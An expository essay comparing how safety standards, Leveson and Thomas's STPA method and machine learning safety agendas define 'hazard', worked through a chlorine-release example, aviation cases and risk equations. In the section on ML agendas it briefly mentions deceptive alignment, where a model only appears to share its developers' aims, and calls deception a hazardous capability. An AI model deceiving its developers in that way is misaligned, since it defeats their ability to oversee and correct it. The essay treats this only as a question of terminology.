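# Two meanings of "hazard" in AI safety: a state of the system or a source of harm

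## What "hazard" means in safety standards and in system safety

In safety engineering, a hazard is something that can lead to an accident. Engineers try to find hazards and remove or control them before anyone gets hurt, but they disagree on what kind of thing a hazard is. Many international standards use the word for a source of harm, such as a poison, a live wire or a heavy load. The American tradition of system safety uses it for a condition that a system gets into, such as poison outside its tank. People who write about the dangers of AI have adopted the word, mostly to mean a source of harm, but they also disagree about its meaning.

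### One chemical, three candidates

Suppose a plant stores chlorine, a poisonous gas, a few kilometres from a town. A valve corrodes, chlorine escapes, and the wind carries it over the houses. The hazard could be the chlorine, its escape, or the wind. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC would call the chlorine the hazard. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a hazard analysis method called STPA, would choose the escape and rule out the wind; a toxic release from a chemical plant is one of their own examples. But *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on safety engineering vocabulary, defines environmental hazards as phenomena in a system's surroundings that substantially raise the risk, which would seem to include a wind blowing towards the town.

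The deaths in the town are a *loss*, which Leveson and Thomas define as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses can therefore include a failed mission, a ruined reputation or a leak of sensitive information, as well as deaths and damage. The ISO term, *harm*, is narrower. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, gives the committees that draft safety standards a common vocabulary. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A stolen customer database is clearly a loss, but calling it a harm stretches the ISO definition.

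A *system* is a set of components that work together towards some goal. The analyst decides where it ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the *boundary* around the parts over which the designers have some control. Everything relevant outside the boundary is the *environment*. In their example of a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the direction of the wind may all contribute to deaths. Engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city stands. On this view, the purpose of naming hazards is to give designers something to prevent, so the wind is not a candidate.

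ISO/IEC define *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the town, these factors are how many people live downwind, how often chlorine gets out, and whether the sirens work. An older definition, which *Definitions and Terminology* traces to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, doesn't refer to hazards at all. It defines risk as the expected value of harm, which in the simplest case is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The chapter suggests that engineers introduced hazards, with their likelihoods and severities, to approximate that quantity. If so, a definition of "hazard" should be judged by how well it helps engineers estimate risk.

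*Threat* is a term from security engineering, where it usually means an adversary or something an adversary might do. A saboteur who opens the chlorine valve is a threat in this sense, but corrosion is not, although it can produce the same cloud. Leveson and Thomas want the hazard stated without specifying its cause, so for them sabotage and corrosion lead to the same hazard.

### The definitions and their dates

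The condition sense dates back to at least the 1970s. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), known as MIL-STD-882A, defines a hazard as an existing or potential condition that can result in a mishap (the military word for an accident). For example, fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, "whereas the fuel itself is not". The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, also defines a hazard as a condition and adds a separate entry for hazardous material, which covers any substance that could cause harm because of its chemical, physical, toxicological or biological nature. Chlorine in a sound tank is therefore a hazardous material but not yet a hazard. The corroded valve is a "causal factor", the standard's term for a mechanism that triggers a hazard. The standard is still in force, and a catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard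 Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with one set of changes, as the current edition.

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly, as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when it meets worst-case conditions in the environment. The hazard must describe the system as a whole, so "the valve has failed" doesn't qualify, because it is a cause, and neither does any state of the environment. A loss must follow in some worst case, but it need not follow every time. If the wind carries the chlorine out to sea, the hazard has still occurred, even though the town is unharmed. The hazard must also be a state that the designers want the system never to enter.

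The source sense has a similarly long history in international standards. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the first edition of Guide 51, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and the 2014 edition uses the same phrase without the article. The 1990 edition sorts hazards by physical type, such as mechanical, electrical, thermal, chemical and biological. The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, takes its definition from the 1999 edition of Guide 51 and includes a note that a qualifier may give either the hazard's origin or the expected harm, as in "toxic hazard" or "drowning hazard".

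Standards for particular industries build on this phrase. ISO 12100, on machinery, uses it unchanged, according to *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), which takes its definition of safety from that standard. ISO 26262, on road vehicles, narrows it. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) paraphrases the narrower definition as a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction in the behaviour of some part of the vehicle, measured against the intended design. This definition keeps the word "source", but unintended braking is much closer to a state of the system than a tank of chlorine is. It also excludes hazards that arise without a malfunction. A pedestrian detector, for example, may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. *AI Hazard Management* describes a companion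 standard, known as SOTIF, that deals with limitations of this sort.

Specialists in disaster risk use "hazard" to mean a damaging event or process, such as a flood, a storm or an earthquake. They account separately for exposure (who and what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily it damages them). An emergency planner in the town would probably call the approaching chlorine cloud the hazard. That is reasonable, because the planner's system is the town and the plant is part of its environment. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, the planner would instead have to name a state of the town, perhaps "residents remain in the path of a toxic cloud".

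| Where the definition stands | Date | What a hazard is | In the chlorine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882A (Department of Defense) | 1977 | An existing or potential condition that can result in a mishap | Chlorine where it should not be |
| Guide 51, first edition (ISO/IEC) | 1990 | A potential source of harm | The chlorine |
| ISO 12100, as Obi and colleagues restate it | 2010 | A potential source of harm | The chlorine |
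| MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense) | 2012 | A real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap | Chlorine where it should not be |
| Guide 51, third edition (ISO/IEC) | 2014 | Potential source of harm | The chlorine |
| STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas) | 2018 | A system state that leads to a loss in a worst-case environment | The plant releases chlorine |
| ISO 26262, as Schnitzer and colleagues paraphrase it | 2018 | A potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour | None: the standard covers road vehicles |
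| Disaster-risk usage | Current | A damaging event or process | The toxic cloud |

The choice of definition affects what "safe" means. ISO/IEC state that all products and systems include hazards, so safety cannot mean the absence of hazards. They define it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from the *conditions* that can cause death, injury or damage. Leveson and Thomas go furthest, treating a hazard as a state that a good design prevents entirely. If an engineer reports that a plant "has four hazards" in the ISO/IEC sense, the plant may be perfectly ordinary. An engineer using Leveson and Thomas's sense could mean that the plant is in an emergency, or that its design must rule out four states.

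### The chain from hazard to harm

The ISO vocabulary also has two terms for the moment when things become dangerous. A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. Guide 51 defines both terms in its 2014 edition, but not in its 1990 edition. In the chlorine example, the chlorine is the hazard, its escape is the hazardous event, people breathing inside the cloud are in a hazardous situation, and their poisoning is the harm.

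Obi and colleagues, who work on robots that take orders from a language model, put the central part of this chain into symbols. They write η for a hazard, p for a person and s for a state of the system, and define

hs(η, p, s) ≜ Exposed(p, η, s).

A hazardous situation is a system state in which the person is exposed to the hazard because conditions of space, time or cause put that person within its reach. A command to the robot is operationally safe if no state the robot passes through while carrying it out is a foreseeable hazardous situation. So a paper that starts by treating a hazard as a source of harm arrives, by defining hazardous situations, at a set of system states to avoid, which is the same kind of object that Leveson and Thomas start with.

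A hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense is not the same as a hazardous situation in ISO's. If a plant releases chlorine on a night when the wind blows out to sea, Leveson and Thomas count a hazard, because only the weather saved the town. In ISO terms, the townspeople were never in a hazardous situation because they were not exposed to the chlorine, though the sea may have been. The definitions also differ for a worker who stands beside a hot press all day. On a plain reading of Guide 51, the worker is in a hazardous situation for the whole shift. Leveson and Thomas would be unlikely to list this as a hazard if the job requires someone to stand there. They would look for a condition worth preventing, such as contact between the worker and the hot surface.

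The ISO term closest to the state sense of "hazard" may be "hazardous event". *Definitions and Terminology* defines an event as a change of state, specified by the states before and after. On that account, the escape of the chlorine is the change from "contained" to "released", and Leveson and Thomas call "released" the hazard. The ISO vocabulary has terms for the change and for the exposure that may follow, but none for the state in between.

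Practitioners often fail to keep the four terms apart. Even the 1990 edition of Guide 51 defines risk through the "rate of occurrence of a hazard causing harm", which fits poorly with defining a hazard as a source, because a source such as chlorine in a tank does not occur at a rate. ISO 45001, the 2018 occupational health and safety standard, defines a hazard as a source but adds a note that hazards can include hazardous situations and circumstances with the potential for exposure. ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces both the definition and the note. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, separates hazards from hazardous situations as Guide 51 does, but Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide, reports that manufacturers often struggle to assign concrete cases to one or the other. Incorrect information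 is a common puzzle because ISO 14971 gives it as an example of a hazard, yet a wrong number on a display cannot injure anybody directly.

AI researchers have inherited this loose usage, including some who know the safety standards well. Schnitzer and colleagues quote Guide 51 and then define "AI hazards" as the root causes of an AI system's failure to do what it should, such as biased training data. In the chlorine story, the root cause would be the corroded valve, which is not the hazard under either Guide 51's or the Department of Defense's definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI developers for borrowing the safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) without the methods that go with it. The paper's own case study lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as one "hazardous event" and deceptive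 alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as another. A capability is not an event; under Guide 51 it would be a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas would probably treat it as one of several things that might contribute to a hazard.

### A split inside engineering

The Department of Defense had published its fuel example by 1977, and ISO and IEC had published "a potential source of harm" by 1990, so the source sense is not a mistake that machine learning researchers introduced. The 2012 military definition omits the fuel example but still defines a hazard as a condition, and the 2014 edition of Guide 51 still defines it as a potential source of harm. The US military itself uses both senses. A glossary from NAVFAC, the Navy's facilities command, defines a hazard as "anything which causes danger, peril, or risk to persons or property", which would include the fuel.

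The state sense also has problems. *Definitions and Terminology* considers a definition very similar to Leveson and Thomas's, in which a hazard is anything that can cause an accident when combined with some reachable state of the environment. The chapter objects that this would make an airliner's routine flight a hazard, because a strong enough storm can cause a loss of control, and it leaves the solution to further research. Leveson and Thomas can answer this objection because they require a hazard to be a state to prevent. They discuss "aircraft in flight" and exclude it, arguing that nobody would build aircraft in order to keep them from flying.

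A drawback of defining a hazard as a state of the system is that whether a state counts as a hazard depends on what the system is for, which analysts can't judge from physics and probability. The presence of chlorine on the site is not a hazard at a plant that needs chlorine, but it might become one if somebody finds a harmless substitute. An analyst who lists sources of harm doesn't have to make this judgement at the outset and would list chlorine in either case.

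The choice between the two senses should depend on what each definition lets an analyst do that the other does not. Precedent can't decide it, because each sense has been used for decades and has a known weakness.

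## How the system-state definition turns a loss into a design requirement

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard so that an analyst can start from unwanted outcomes and arrive, within a page or two, at requirements a designer can build to. Their method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model who controls what in the system, identify commands that would be dangerous, and work out how those commands could arise. The analyst identifies hazards in the first step, and all the later steps refer back to them, so a badly worded hazard causes problems in all of them.

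STPA rests on STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents happen. Older models treat an accident as a chain of failures, and engineers who use them try to make parts more reliable or put barriers between one failure and the next. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen because nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. The sensors on its landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but it wasn't in the software requirements. The software took the signals for a touchdown and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, so an engineer looking for failed components would have found none. But designers could have set out to prevent the state "the lander is falling too fast to survive the landing".

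### Losses and the boundary

The analyst first asks stakeholders what they value and turns each answer into a loss. Leveson and Thomas's sample list runs from loss of life or injury to people (L-1) to loss of power generation (L-8), and includes damage to the vehicle (L-2), a failed mission (L-4) and dissatisfied customers (L-5). A loss should not mention components or causes such as human error, because the analyst has not looked for causes yet.

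Stakeholders may also rank the losses. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) ranks them for a robot that services the heat-resistant tiles of the Space Shuttle, with loss of the orbiter and its crew at the top and damage to the robot at the bottom. A customer can then base a policy on the ranking. In her example, designers must eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure people or damage the orbiter, but need only make a reasonable effort to do so where the worst outcome is a damaged robot.

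The next step is to draw the system's boundary, which Leveson admits is arbitrary. She draws it around what designers can control because nobody can hold them responsible for the rest. People in aviation often call a mountain in an aircraft's path a hazard. Leveson would say the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, which pilots and designers can do something about. Her definition covers this case because a hazard may lie in the system's relationship to something in its environment, as well as in the system itself.

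### Stating a hazard and inverting it

A hazard statement has three parts: the system, the unsafe condition, and a link to the losses that could follow. The analyst inverts the condition to get a *safety constraint*, then links the constraint to the hazard. Leveson and Thomas use the separation between aircraft as an example.

| | System | Condition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard H-1 | Aircraft | Come closer together in flight than the separation standards allow | L-1, L-2, L-4, L-5 |
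| Constraint SC-1 | Aircraft | Must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects | H-1 |
| Constraint SC-3 | Aircraft | If they violate minimum separation, something must detect it and act to prevent a collision | H-1 |

SC-1 prevents the hazard, while SC-3 limits the loss if the hazard occurs anyway. (The links to losses are a matter of judgement too. H-1 has no link to L-3, damage to objects outside the vehicle, although wreckage from a collision over a city would surely cause some.)

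SC-3 is possible because two aircraft that are too close have not yet collided. *What is System Safety?*, an introductory chapter, gives this chance to intervene as the reason for identifying hazards. When a reactor gets too hot, for example, there may still be time to start the emergency cooling. Leveson accepts hazards described either as events ("the plant releases chemicals") or as conditions ("there are chemicals in the atmosphere"), provided the analyst is consistent. For a constraint like SC-3, a condition seems the better choice because it lasts long enough for somebody to respond.

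Neither constraint specifies a solution. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing "install a collision avoidance system" at this stage, because committing early can hide better options. A solution can also create new hazards. Most commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, and Leveson lists separate hazards for it, including that it might contribute to a near collision or to a manoeuvre into the ground. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and the ground controller gave the pilots conflicting instructions. TCAS and the controller were both meant to keep aircraft apart, and Leveson lists the unresolved conflict between their responsibilities as one of the causes.

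Inverting hazards into constraints early in design can expose conflicts between requirements while they are still easy to fix. Leveson lists six hazards for a train's automatic doors, including a door opening when the train isn't properly aligned with a platform and passengers being unable to open the doors to escape between stations. The resulting constraints conflict, because the first allows doors to open only at a platform and the second requires that passengers be able to open them anywhere. Leveson resolves this by adding an emergency exception to the platform constraint and requiring that the train has stopped. Listing "doors" as a source of danger would not have revealed the conflict.

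### What does not count as a hazard

Leveson and Thomas count something as a hazard only if it is a state of the system, leads to a loss in some worst case, and is something to prevent.

Under this definition, a hazard must be a system state, so "brake failure", "engine failure" and "operator is distracted" don't qualify. These are causes, and an analyst who starts with one cause may overlook the others. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which an aircraft landed on a very wet runway and its wheels skimmed over the water. The software relied partly on wheel speed to detect whether the aircraft was on the ground, and it prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway into a small hill. The hazard "aircraft leaves the runway" covers this accident, whereas "brake failure" would miss it. People trained in older methods often write hazards as deviations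 from a specified function, which assumes that the specification is correct. They can then miss cases such as a crew flying a sound aircraft into a hillside.

In the chlorine example, the same requirement rules out the wind as a hazard. The analyst still counts the wind among the worst-case conditions in the definition, but doesn't write a constraint on it.

Under the system-state definition, a hazard must be something to prevent, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard. Leveson uses this example against definitions that call anything with the potential to do harm a hazard. She argues that almost every system state has that potential, and that a designer of air traffic control can't do much about aircraft leaving the ground. Her argument works well against the older military definition, in which a hazard is a condition that can result in a mishap, but less well against ISO and IEC, which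 define hazards as sources of harm rather than states and accept that every product contains some hazards.

Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because reviewers find it hard to see what is missing from a long list. They also ban the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions. The hazard list is supposed to define what "unsafe" means for the system, so "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular and gives a designer no specific condition to invert into a requirement. They ban "unintended" and "accidental" for the same reason.

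Published examples don't always follow these rules. Leveson's 2011 list for air traffic control includes an aircraft entering "an unsafe atmospheric region", and she explains separately that this means icing, wind shear and thunderstorms. One of the handbook's hazards is that a drone does not complete its surveillance mission, which is almost the same as the loss it links to, "loss of mission". This hazard can lead to the loss without any unfavourable conditions in the environment, so distinguishing the two serves no purpose in this case. The method seems to fit physical accidents better than failed missions.

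The criteria can only remove bad entries from a list of hazards that someone has already drawn up. Leveson says that no tools exist for identifying hazards, and that there is no right or wrong set, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. Sometimes an authority decides. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including an accident that produces a nuclear yield.

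### From hazards to commands and sensors

After listing the hazards, the analyst models the *control structure* in a diagram. Controllers appear above the things they control, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In Leveson and Thomas's aviation example, air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the automation, and the automation operates the physical aircraft. A controller may be a person, a computer or an organisation. Each acts on a *process model*, its information about the state of what it controls, and that information may be wrong. The diagram does not imply that every command is obeyed, since pilots may disregard an instruction when safety requires it.

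The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can do this in four ways:

- the controller does not give it;
- the controller gives it when it should not, or gives the wrong amount;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

One example is "the automatic brake controller provides the brake command during a normal take-off". It names the controller, the type of error, the command and the context, and the analyst adds a link to a hazard. The context is essential because braking is not dangerous in itself, and engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the Mars lander in the same form: the computer gave the command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft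 was in the air. The computer's process model showed the spacecraft on the ground because the feedback had indicated a touchdown.

Every unsafe control action must trace back to a hazard. If an analyst finds an important one that doesn't, the list of hazards is probably incomplete and needs revising. This check is useful but partial. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but they don't claim this for any list of hazards.

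Engineers can trace a loss through a hazard to a detailed design requirement. One hazard in the handbook that can lead to loss of life is H-4, in which an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. A more specific version, or *sub-hazard*, is that uneven braking turns the aircraft towards them. The matching constraint is that uneven braking must not cause a loss of directional control. To satisfy it, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it has to detect skids, which requires wheel-speed feedback.

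### The definition in symbols

Let S be the set of states the system can be in, and let E be the set of environments the analyst agrees to consider, called the *admissible* environments. The dangerous states are

D(E) = { s ∈ S : there is an e ∈ E such that (s, e) leads to a loss }.

One bad environment is enough to put a state in D(E), however rare that environment is. Now let N be the set of states the system must normally be in to do its job. The hazards are the dangerous states that are not in N:

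H = D(E) \ N.

A system that never enters D(E) is safe in every admissible environment, so inverting a dangerous state produces a useful requirement. A system that stays out of H has a weaker guarantee, because it can still be, for example, "in flight", which belongs to both D(E) and N. The analyst has to find narrower states, such as "in flight and too close to another aircraft", and make sure every route from flying to a loss passes through at least one of them.

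The result depends on E, and enlarging E can add dangerous states but never remove any. If an analyst of the chlorine plant cares only about the town and includes in E only winds that blow out to sea, a release is not in D(E). Adding a wind towards the houses puts a release in D(E), and adding earthquakes puts a full tank there too. The plant needs full tanks, so the useful hazard would be narrower, such as "the plant stores chlorine that an earthquake would release".

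"Worst case" therefore means the worst case among the environments that somebody has chosen to consider. *Definitions and Terminology* discusses a version limited to environments that can plausibly occur, even if they are unlikely. Leveson and Thomas's definition sets no such limit and leaves the choice to the analyst. There is a good reason to consider a wide range of environments. Leveson points out that companies may build dangerous plants far from any town, and people may then move closer for the jobs or the cheap land. An analyst who had considered only empty countryside would have missed a hazard that the plant had from the day it opened.

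The system boundary matters just as much, because widening it moves facts from the environment, e, to the system's state, s. For the plant's designers, the location of the houses belongs to the environment. If the system includes the local government, the location becomes part of the system's state. "People live where a release would reach them" is then a possible hazard, and zoning laws and evacuation plans are possible controls. In Leveson's example of an automatic door, the hazard for the door alone is that it closes on somebody. In a building, people may also be unable to get out during a fire. On a train, the door might open between stations, a hazard that an engineer could not derive from studying only the door.

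### Leveson's breakdown of risk

The definition of a hazard contains no probabilities. Leveson adds them in two stages. The *hazard level* combines the severity of the hazard, meaning the worst damage it could do in the most unfavourable environment, with the likelihood that the hazard occurs. The *risk level* combines the hazard level with the likelihood that the hazard leads to an accident and with "hazard exposure or duration". Exposure here means how long the hazard lasts, not who or what it could harm. Leveson gave the same breakdown in her earlier book, *Safeware* (1995), where she noted that engineers sometimes call the likelihood that the hazard leads to an accident "danger" and the duration "latency".

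For the chlorine plant, the inputs are how many people a release could kill on the worst possible night, how often chlorine escapes, how long it stays in the air, and how often an escape harms anyone. Leveson doesn't give a formula for combining them. Multiplying the worst-case severity by the likelihoods would usually overstate the expected harm, because it treats every accident as the worst one. *What is System Safety?* avoids this by sorting accidents into classes of severity and estimating how likely the hazard is to lead to an accident in each class.

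### Ladkin's three-object machine

Ladkin (1998) tested Leveson's definitions on an imaginary machine simple enough to calculate exactly. He used the wording from *Safeware*, in which a hazard, together with other conditions in the environment, "will lead inevitably to an accident".

The machine's world has three objects, x, y and z, each at position 1, 2 or 3. Only one object moves at a time, always up one position, and all possible moves are equally likely. The system consists of x and y, and z is its environment. Three digits give the positions, so 123 means x is at 1, y at 2 and z at 3. That is the only loss. The system starts with x and y at 1, and z is equally likely to start at any position. The goal is to get y to 3 while x stays at 1.

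Ladkin finds one hazard, the system state 12–, where the dash stands for any position of z. If z moves to 3 in that state, the loss follows. The starting state 11– is not a hazard under the 1995 definition, because even if z is already at 3, x might move instead of y, and then no loss occurs. But if y moves, the world goes straight from 113 to 123, so an accident happens without a hazard before it.

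The probability of a loss is 49/162 (about 30%), made up of 5/81 (about 6%) from accidents that follow the hazard and 13/54 (about 24%) from accidents that come directly from the starting state. About four out of five losses therefore bypass the hazard, and anyone who calculated risk from hazards alone would miss them.

Ladkin also argues that Leveson's breakdown of risk fails even for accidents that do follow the hazard. The probability that the hazard occurs is 7/27, so the "danger" would have to be 5/21 for the two to multiply to 5/81. He rejects 5/21 because no path, state or transition in the machine has a probability with 21 in the denominator.

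This objection is mistaken. The danger is the probability of an accident given that the hazard has occurred, and it doesn't have to match the probability along any single path. In 3/27 of runs, the system enters the hazard with z = 1, and the chance of an accident from there is 1/9. In 4/27 of runs, it enters with z = 2, and the chance is 1/3. The weighted average is 5/21, so multiplication works. The calculation does show that danger depends on both the hazard and how often each environment is present when the hazard arises, which a worst-case analysis doesn't record.

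The accidents that bypass the hazard are a more serious problem. Ladkin considers replacing "inevitably" with a probability threshold, but finds that this doesn't help. If the threshold is low enough to make the starting state a hazard, every state from which an accident is possible becomes one. If it is higher, accidents from the starting state still happen without a hazard preceding them. He sees some merit in Leveson's stricter version, because it separates states where an accident requires only bad conditions in the environment from states where the system must also make a further move. Engineers should avoid the first kind of state, and can block the further move in the second. But he concludes that the foundations of system safety are "logically unsatisfactory".

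Leveson dropped "inevitably" from the 2011 definition, and the handbook omits it too, but both keep "will lead to". Taken literally, that is too strong even for their main example, because pilots may still swerve when two aircraft get too close, and SC-3 would be pointless if nobody could prevent the collision. The wording makes sense if the worst case includes the failure of any later response. Leveson and Thomas apply the same reasoning to unsafe control actions when they tell analysts not to dismiss one because a safeguard exists or the crew might recover in time. On this reading, Ladkin's starting state is dangerous after all, because y might move while z is at 3. It still isn't a hazard, because the machine has to start there and so the state belongs to N.

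The definition is also more useful for preventing accidents than for measuring risk. The loss state 123 is included in 12–, so a rule that kept the system out of 12– would block both routes to the accident. But it would also stop the machine from reaching its goal, because y has to pass through 2 on the way to 3. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, 12– would have to be removed from the list of hazards too.

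The designers need control over more than x and y to get a machine that works. Suppose they move the boundary to include z. They can then require that y never moves to 2 while z is at 3, and that z never moves to 3 while the system is in 12–. The machine can now reach its goal from two of its three starting positions, but from the third it has to stop short of the goal. The first rule is the inverse of an unsafe control action, which is a move that is harmless in one context and causes a loss in another. STPA can therefore deal with Ladkin's accident, although his criticism still applies to anyone who wants to calculate total risk by adding up hazards.

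*Definitions and Terminology* instead drops "will lead to" and requires only that a hazard substantially raise the risk. This reverses Leveson's order, in which risk is derived from hazards, so an analyst would need some estimate of risk before listing any hazards. Leveson and Thomas's analyst can start with a list of losses and a rough idea of the system, before there is a design from which to estimate risk.

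## How machine learning safety agendas use the word

Leveson and Thomas describe an analyst who studies one system to set requirements for it. Researchers who draw up agendas for machine learning (ML) safety usually want to sort research problems that matter for many systems, including some that nobody has built yet. Dan Hendrycks, who wrote two such agendas with colleagues while at UC Berkeley, uses "hazard" to mean a source of danger and counts a very wide range of things as sources.

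### One word for four research areas

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four areas. Robustness researchers try to build models that cope with attacks and rare events. Monitoring researchers look for ways to watch models and find out what they can do. Alignment researchers try to give models objectives that match human values. Systemic safety researchers use machine learning to improve the surroundings in which people run these models, for example by patching insecure code.

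The paper went through five versions between September 2021 and June 2022. The abstract of the fourth, from April 2022, describes all four areas in terms of hazards. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, alignment means reducing "inherent model hazards", and systemic safety means reducing "systemic hazards". The paper's listing page still shows this abstract, although the fifth version's PDF has different wording. *ML Safety*, a web page for researchers in the field, repeats these descriptions almost word for word.

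The rest of the fourth version relies much less on the word. A summary table near the start covers the same four areas without mentioning hazards. It describes alignment, for instance, as building models that represent and safely optimise hard-to-specify human values. The abstract seems to use "hazard" as a common label for four research areas that can be described without it.

The word "hazard" covers dangers in different places. Robust models withstand hazards from outside, and the immediate danger is to the model's own performance. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which may be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. In alignment, the hazard is in the model and endangers the people around it. Systemic hazards are in the model's surroundings, such as vulnerable software or badly informed institutions. For Leveson and Thomas,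 an odd stop sign would be part of a self-driving car's environment, and the hazard would be something like "the car enters a junction when it should have stopped".

The paper also uses "hazard" inconsistently, sometimes for a thing itself and sometimes for what that thing causes. Hendrycks and colleagues list late safety research, the new complexities of ML systems and competitive pressure as "sources of hazards". If a hazard is itself a source of danger, these are causes of such sources. They suggest scanning models for capabilities that could create hazards, but then call deception a "hazardous capability", which makes the capability sound like the hazard. The inconsistency matters little in an agenda, because a reader choosing a research problem can still tell what the problem is. It would matter more to somebody compiling a list of hazards to control.

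### The definitions of 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out to define these terms properly. Their subject is existential risk, or x-risk, which they define as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They complain that writing about such risks from AI relies on an "inchoate" kind of hazard analysis, and they offer concepts that other industries have tested. Four of their definitions concern hazards:

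- *hazard*: anything dangerous that has the potential to do harm;
- *inherent hazard*: one that a system characteristically poses, such as the hazardous materials in a chemical plant;
- *systemic hazard*: one that comes from the broader social and technical system, including its safety culture and management;
- *threat*: a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability.

They also define a *failure mode* as a particular way in which a system might fail.

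In the chlorine example, the chlorine is an inherent hazard, managers who skip inspections are a systemic hazard, and a saboteur is a threat. A valve that corrodes until it leaks is a failure mode. Like the ISO vocabulary, this vocabulary has no separate term for the state of chlorine being loose in the air. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, lists hazardous materials separately from hazards.

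The definition of a threat makes a person a kind of hazard. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* is less definite and says that threats can either lead to hazards or be hazards themselves. Leveson and Thomas would treat sabotage as a cause of a hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite two works for their definition of a hazard. One is a 2008 guide to emergency management vocabulary published by FEMA, the US disaster agency. The other is Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which argues against defining a hazard that way.

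The emergency management guide is the more likely model, because Hendrycks and Mazeika break risk into the same parts as disaster specialists do.

### Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika write the risk from a given hazard as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

"Hazard" here stands for the hazard's severity and prevalence. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation isn't meant for numerical calculation. They use it to show three ways to reduce a risk, with a chemical plant, a car and a data leak as examples. *Risk Decomposition*, a web page with exercises for a textbook that Hendrycks later wrote, adds the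 example of a car on an icy road.

| Risk | Reduce the hazard | Reduce exposure | Reduce vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak from a plant | Use less dangerous chemicals | Build the plant far from populated areas | Give workers protective clothing |
| Car crash | Drive more slowly | Choose less dangerous roads | Wear a seatbelt |
| Data leak through an outside vendor | Use more trusted vendors | Limit access to rooms that hold sensitive data | Encrypt the data |
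| Car crash on an icy road | Put grit on the road | Drive less in icy weather | Fit safety features and wear a seatbelt |

Choosing a better road reduces exposure in one car example, while improving the road reduces the hazard in the other. Both answers are reasonable because the hazard is a fast car in the first example and ice in the second. The equation helps only after someone has decided what the hazard is. The chemical plant example also omits the most obvious measure, stopping the leak. A sounder valve would fit under "prevalence", but only if the hazard is the leak and not the chemical.

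To combine several hazards, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest weighting the risk from each by its probability. This might count frequency twice, since "Hazard" already includes prevalence. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), avoids the problem with a version it calls the disaster risk equation:

Risk = Σₕ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h).

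Probability and severity together make up the "intrinsic hazard level". The textbook explains the terms with a slippery floor. Exposure depends on how many people cross the floor and how long it stays wet, and probability is the chance that somebody who is already walking on it will slip. Severity depends on how hard the floor is, and vulnerability on things like age and bone density. (This is broader than Leveson's "exposure", which covers only duration.)

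The sum is over hazardous *events*, although the same chapter defines a hazard as a *source* of danger. One of its examples is a shark, which is a hazard but poses no risk if nobody goes into the water. Only the shark attack has a probability. The first edition of Guide 51 has the same problem where it refers to the rate at which a hazard occurs.

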